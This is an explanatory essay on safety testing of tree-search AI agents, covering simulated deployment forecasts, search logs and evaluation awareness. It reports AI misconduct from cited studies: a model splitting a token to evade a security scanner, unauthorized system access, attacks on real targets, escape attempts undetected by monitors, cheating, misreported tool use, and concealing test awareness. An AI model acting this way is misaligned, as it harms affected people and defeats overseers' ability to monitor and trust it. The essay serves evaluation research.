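OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was correct in seven of the 13.

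For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors. Of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed substantially, it did better on eight. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a safety team most needs a forecast.

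The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

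Rare behavior is a bigger problem for an agent that searches. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If an agent drew 1,000 candidates for each decision, an action with a one in 200,000 chance of being drawn would appear among them about once every 200 decisions.

Agents also need results from their tools. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, earlier tool results and read-only connections to other services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different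 path, as most branches of a tree search would, so a whole simulated tree may not be as realistic as a single path.

### Bad actions proposed, tried and chosen

For each candidate, the log of a search should include the situation, the action, its prior and all its scores. It should also include whether the agent executed the action, whether it did so on the live system or in a copy, and why the search dropped it. For the refund agent with a budget of 100 simulations, a summary of the log would be:

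| Action | Prior | Score | Visits | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| File the form | 0.70 | 0.3 | 29 | Dropped: fewer visits than the supervisor |
| Ask a supervisor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71 | Chosen |
| Use the saved login | 0.05 | None | 0 | Dropped: budget ran out before a visit |

The final path contains only a polite message to a supervisor. But according to the log, no part of the system rejected the login.

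Testers can use such logs to calculate how often a search proposes a bad action, how often it tries one, and how often it finally chooses one. The invented figures below are for an agent whose proposer generates a bad action in 1% of draws.

| Version of the agent | Searches that propose a bad action | Searches that try one | Searches that choose one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 100 candidates | 63% | 60% | 1% |
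| With a filter that checks actions before execution | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| With a scorer that ignores permission | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| Original, 10 candidates | 10% | 9% | 0.2% |

A tester who counted only final choices would see no difference between the original agent and the one with the filter. But on a live system, where rejected branches can do harm, the filter would prevent most of it. The proposal rate per search also depends on the budget, so testers should report the rate per candidate too.

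These rates differed in the attack study by Wu and colleagues, for the agent that could make a second attempt after a review. With a sound reviewer, the attack success rate was 25%. In 18% of tasks the reviewer accepted a hijacked first attempt, and in 7% the second attempt went wrong. But 31% of first attempts had served the attacker, and the agent had already carried them out when the reviewer read them. On a live website, the attacker would have succeeded on at least 31% of tasks.

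Testers should also record the order of the actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful in sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to run for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked a command that contained an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of failure. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The model was a single persistent agent, but a search tree would need the same review along each branch.

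### Reading a search tree as evidence

A tester can use the search tree to find out whether a safe action was available and how close its score was to those of the other actions, which a transcript of the chosen path doesn't show. If the refund agent used the login and contacting the supervisor was never a candidate, the proposer needs attention. If contacting the supervisor was a candidate but scored lower, the scorer needs attention.

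A tester can also use a tree to predict some behaviour without running the model again. A tester who saw the log above could try the login once in the test copy and get its score of 0.9. The tester could then apply the PUCT formula to the stored priors and scores, and predict that the login will have the most visits at 195 simulations. This works only if the tree already contains the important branches, because a larger budget or a different scorer may lead the search to situations that nobody has recorded.

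The amount of material is a serious obstacle. With Koh and colleagues' settings, a single search can generate up to 380 outputs, so 1,000 searches could produce 380,000. Even ordinary transcripts are now too numerous for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The company first checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple first stage and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This scan found no further incidents as severe as the four, but that result depends on how well both stages detect problems.

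Scores don't come with reasons, either. A score of 0.3 for the login could reflect the missing permission or a prediction that the login would fail. Testers can have the scoring model explain each score, but the explanation may be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the security incident during AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5. It found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

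Finally, a model can compare options internally and write down only one. The recorded tree then has a single branch, however many options the model considered. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A lot of useful reasoning can therefore leave no record, though this result doesn't prove that Astra runs anything like a tree search internally.

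The same tests included a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. In the technical report on these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

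### Should a rejected action count against the system?

One view is that testers shouldn't penalize an agent for proposing the login. A proposer is supposed to list options, and some of them will be bad. If the scaffold rejects duplicates, the model may end up listing the login whatever its inclinations. An agent that considers the login and rejects it for lack of permission has arguably passed a harder test than one that never thought of it. Penalizing proposals could also backfire, because a model trained to stop listing bad options may still consider them without writing them down, and testers would lose the evidence.

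The opposing view is that a single change could lead the agent to choose an action it had rejected. The developer may adjust the scorer, an attacker may mislead it, or a user may pay for a larger search budget. Some bad actions also fail by luck. OpenAI's long-running model once issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity, which fairly describes the damage, but the model deserves no credit for the timeout.

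When the agent's search proposes a login and then rejects it, the reason for the rejection seems to matter most. If the scorer rejected the login because the agent had no permission, the system worked, and the report should include the proposal only as a measure of how much depends on the scorer. If the login was rejected because it was slow, or because the budget ran out, it should count as a warning. An action that the agent tried on a live system should count in full, even if the search later abandoned that branch.

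Actions tried in a copy are harder to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. In their case, the model was wrong about this and real people were at risk. But when a developer deliberately provides a copy for the search to use, trying the login there harms nobody. The tester still needs to check that the agent doesn't try the same action when the live system replaces the copy.

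### When the model suspects a test

All these rates can mislead if the model behaves differently in a test, and current models are good at recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It identified 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations and 5% from simulated deployment.

Models don't always mention their suspicions that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts contained evidence that awareness of a test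 had shaped a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

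A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) at first seems to contradict this. In one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. But the sentence also hints at what the test measures, so this result may be compatible with the earlier one. peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

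Testers can use a kind of search to make their tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) applied this to automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario for another. At each step, the auditing model generated several candidate actions, revised them using feedback from a copy of the model under test, and kept the most realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10%. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. In coding tasks, running the model inside ordinary coding-agent software also helped, which is another reason to test the complete system.

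Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits with many branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behavior than the realistic audits did, but it was less realistic. Because it was selected as the worst of many, it is evidence of what the model can be led to do, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model would do it.

None of these experiments tested whether suspicion of being tested affects a tree search, where it could influence the scorer as well as the proposer. If it led the scorer to give cautious actions higher scores, the agent would choose fewer bad actions in the test than in real use, even though it proposed just as many. Testers could check for this by having the scorer rate the same candidates twice, once in an obvious test and once in a realistic setting.
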